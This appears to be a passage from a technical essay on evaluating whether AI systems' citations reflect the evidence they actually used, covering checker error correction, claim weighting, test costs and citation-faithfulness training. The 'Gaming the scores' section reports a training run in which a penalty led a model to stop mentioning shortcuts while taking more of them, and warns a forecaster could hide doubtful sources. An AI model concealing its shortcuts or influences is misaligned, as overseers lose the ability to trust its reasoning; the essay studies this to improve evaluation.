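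That uncertainty can be large. The corrected rate in the example is 2%, but if people label 200 faulty and 200 sound claims to measure the checker, the 95% interval runs from 0% to 5.7%, even if the claims are independent. Most of the uncertainty comes from f, because nearly all the claims are sound and a small error in f greatly changes the estimated number of wrong flags. Labeling more sound claims therefore helps much more than labeling more faulty ones.

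When faults are rare, having a person read every flagged claim works better still. Here that means reading 68 claims, of which 19 are faulty. Dividing 19 by the 95% catch rate gives an estimate of 20 faulty claims in 1,000, or 2%, with an interval of about 1.1% to 2.9%. False alarms no longer affect the estimate, but the catch rate still does. Evaluators usually measure the catch rate by planting errors, and if real errors are harder to spot than planted ones, the estimated fault rate will be too low.

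The correction can also produce an impossible negative rate if the checker flags fewer claims than its estimated false-alarm rate predicts. Three of the four corrected rates for a film catalogue in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) were negative, and one of the checker's error rates there was estimated from only three labelled cases.

A correction worked out for one system may be wrong for another. Suppose 2% of each of two assistants' claims are faulty, but the second writes more complicated sentences, so the checker wrongly flags 8% of its sound claims instead of 5%. Using the first assistant's correction for both gives estimated rates of faulty claims of 2% for the first and 5.3% for the second. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) reports a comparison on biology questions in which using the same correction for two models ranked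 the less accurate one higher with high confidence. For one judge in that test, s − f was 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on the other's. Fiedler recommends measuring the judge separately for each model and being very cautious when s − f is small.

### Weighting claims by their effect on the conclusion

A corrected error rate still counts every claim equally. Suppose a 200-claim summary concludes that a drug works. Six claims each describe a favourable trial, three each describe an unfavourable one, and the other 191 cover the drug's history, chemistry and doses. A reader starts at even odds. Each favourable trial doubles the odds that the drug works and each unfavourable one halves them, so the final odds are 2⁶/2³, or 8 to 1, and the reader should be 89% confident that it works.

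Now suppose all six favourable claims are faulty. The summary's citation support is still 97%, since 194 of the 200 claims are sound. But without those six claims the odds are 1 to 8, and the reader's confidence should be 11%.

To reflect this, an evaluator can weight each claim by how far the conclusion moves when that claim alone is missing:

wᵢ = |P − P₋ᵢ|

Here P is the probability of the conclusion given all the claims, and P₋ᵢ is the probability without claim i. Removing one favourable trial lowers the probability from 89% to 80%, so its weight is about 9 points. Removing one unfavourable trial raises it to 94%, so its weight is about 5 points. The other claims have no weight. The six faulty claims account for 77% of the total weight, and weighted citation support is 23%.

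Removing claims one at a time has the same weakness as removing sources one at a time. If two claims report the same trial, each may seem unimportant because the other remains. It helps to also remove all the faulty claims together and report the effect on the conclusion. In this example, the effect is a fall from 89% to 11%.

Deciding what the conclusion would be without a particular claim is harder. For medical trials, an evaluator can recalculate a meta-analysis without it. In other fields, experts have to judge, and they may disagree. Asking the assistant would show which claims influenced it, but it may have given great weight to a worthless claim. It is useful to know both how much weight the assistant gave a claim and how much the claim deserved, because the assistant's reasoning is at fault if a claim changed its conclusion and should not have.

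### Costs and realism

Running the forecaster once on each of 300 questions with all five versions of its evidence takes 1,500 runs. Doing this 14 times would take 21,000. Running everything once and then repeating only 30 of the questions 14 times would take about 3,500.

Literature summaries take more runs to test because they cite more sources. If a report cites 50 papers and the evaluator removes each in turn, with four reruns per paper, testing that report takes 200 extra runs. Removing papers in groups avoids many of these runs, because a group whose removal has no effect needs no further testing unless the same information appears elsewhere in the report.

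Cheap checkers can do much of the claim checking. In Leung and colleagues' test, the most expensive checker cost 49 times as much per decision as the cheapest, but the checkers' differences in accuracy at judging whether a source supported a claim were within the margin of error. Few published evaluations let readers compare costs. Xu and colleagues' survey of forecasting agents cites an audit of 12 benchmark papers, in which none of the eight papers on agents reported what the runs cost.

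A test that is easy to build may not resemble ordinary use. False articles written by language models fit the question perfectly and are unusually persuasive to other models. News reports that a publisher later corrected, and papers that a journal later retracted, are more realistic faults, though a model's training data may include the correction or retraction. The questions can be artificial too. Paleka and colleagues describe a set of forecasting questions generated from news stories, including one about whether a body would turn up in a rubbish bin on a particular block in Detroit. Nobody would have asked that before it happened, so a model can infer the answer from the question.

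Tests also tend to contain far more bad evidence than real work does. The checker whose flags are right 28% of the time when 2% of claims are faulty would be right 95% of the time if half the claims were faulty. An evaluator can plant many faults to measure the two error rates, but should then recalculate the share of correct flags using the proportion of faulty claims that users are likely to encounter.

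### Gaming the scores

Once a score affects sales or training, developers have a reason to raise it by any means. A citation-support score is easy to inflate with harmless claims. An assistant with 170 supported claims out of 200 scores 85%. If it adds 100 dates and definitions, each with a good citation, its score rises to 90%. The conclusion still rests on the same evidence, so a score that weights claims by importance would barely change.

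Penalising a model for what it admits is riskier, because the model may stop admitting it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report, describes a small training run, not used for any released model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also affected the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less common in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the 26% reflects a real increase in shortcuts, unmentioned ones became about four times as common.

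In a comparable run without the penalty on its reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start, so the penalty probably caused the change.

The same thing could happen to a forecaster. If a developer penalises every rationale that mentions a doubtful source, the forecaster may learn to stop mentioning the source but still let it affect the probability. Readers would then lose their main protection against planted articles, which is that forecasters usually name them. A safer rule is to penalise the doubtful source's effect on the forecast and never its disclosure. Evaluators can also keep some ablation and injection tests out of training so that a system can't learn to pass those specific tests.

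### Training models to cite what they used

Some developers already reward good citations in training, but most of these rewards measure whether the cited text supports the claim. *DR Tulu* (2025), which trains deep research agents, gives credit when cited passages support a claim and when the citations point to passages that exist. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) weights the content of citations at 0.6 and their format at 0.4, so an answer with perfectly formatted citations that support nothing could still earn 0.4 out of 1.

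*Chaining the Evidence* (2026) uses a reward that requires the agent to identify each intermediate fact, support it with a cited page and connect the supported facts to the final answer. Irrelevant citations therefore earn no reward. But an agent that already knew the answer could still meet all these conditions by finding supporting pages afterwards.

Rewarding a model for faithful citations requires changing the evidence and measuring how its output responds. *SelfCite* (Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues, 2025) bases its reward on two tests. Removing the cited text should make the model's statement less likely, and keeping only the cited text should leave it about as likely as before. Training on this reward, or using it to choose the best of several answers, improved a standard citation score by up to 5.3 points.

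In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) train models to name a source only when their answer depends on it. The model answers each question once with a piece of information, such as a user's suggestion or a retrieved passage, and four times without it. The information counts as influential if the model gives the suggested answer with it and at most once without it. It doesn't count if the model gives that answer at least three times without it. The researchers then correct the last line of the model's original response, which names what the model relied on, and train the model on the corrected version.

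The evaluation scores models by balanced accuracy, so a model that always names the source and one that never does both get 0.50. Eleven leading models scored between 0.50 and 0.66 when the information was a user's suggestion. GPT-5 mini named the suggestion in 71% of the cases where it mattered, but also in 65% of those where it didn't. Four smaller open models scored between 0.49 and 0.80 before training and between 0.85 and 0.90 after it.

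A model trained to acknowledge influences in its reasoning scored 0.74 there but only 0.50 in its final answer, which is usually all that a user reads. The skill also transferred only partly, and training only on users' suggestions made models worse at attributing other kinds of information, such as retrieved passages.

Four reruns give a noisy label in borderline cases. If a model would give the suggested answer half the time without the information, the method labels the information influential 31% of the time, labels it not influential 31% of the time, and otherwise leaves the case out. The experiments also used mostly short factual questions with one piece of information each. A long report draws on dozens of overlapping sources, so the removal test would often show that no single source mattered.

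*ATTRICITE* (2026) avoids reruns by rewarding a model for finding the paper that a published author cited for a given passage. This takes few resources and guarantees that the reference exists, but it treats human citations as correct. A model trained this way on Banchhor and colleagues' sentence about bixonimania would have been rewarded for citing the hoax.
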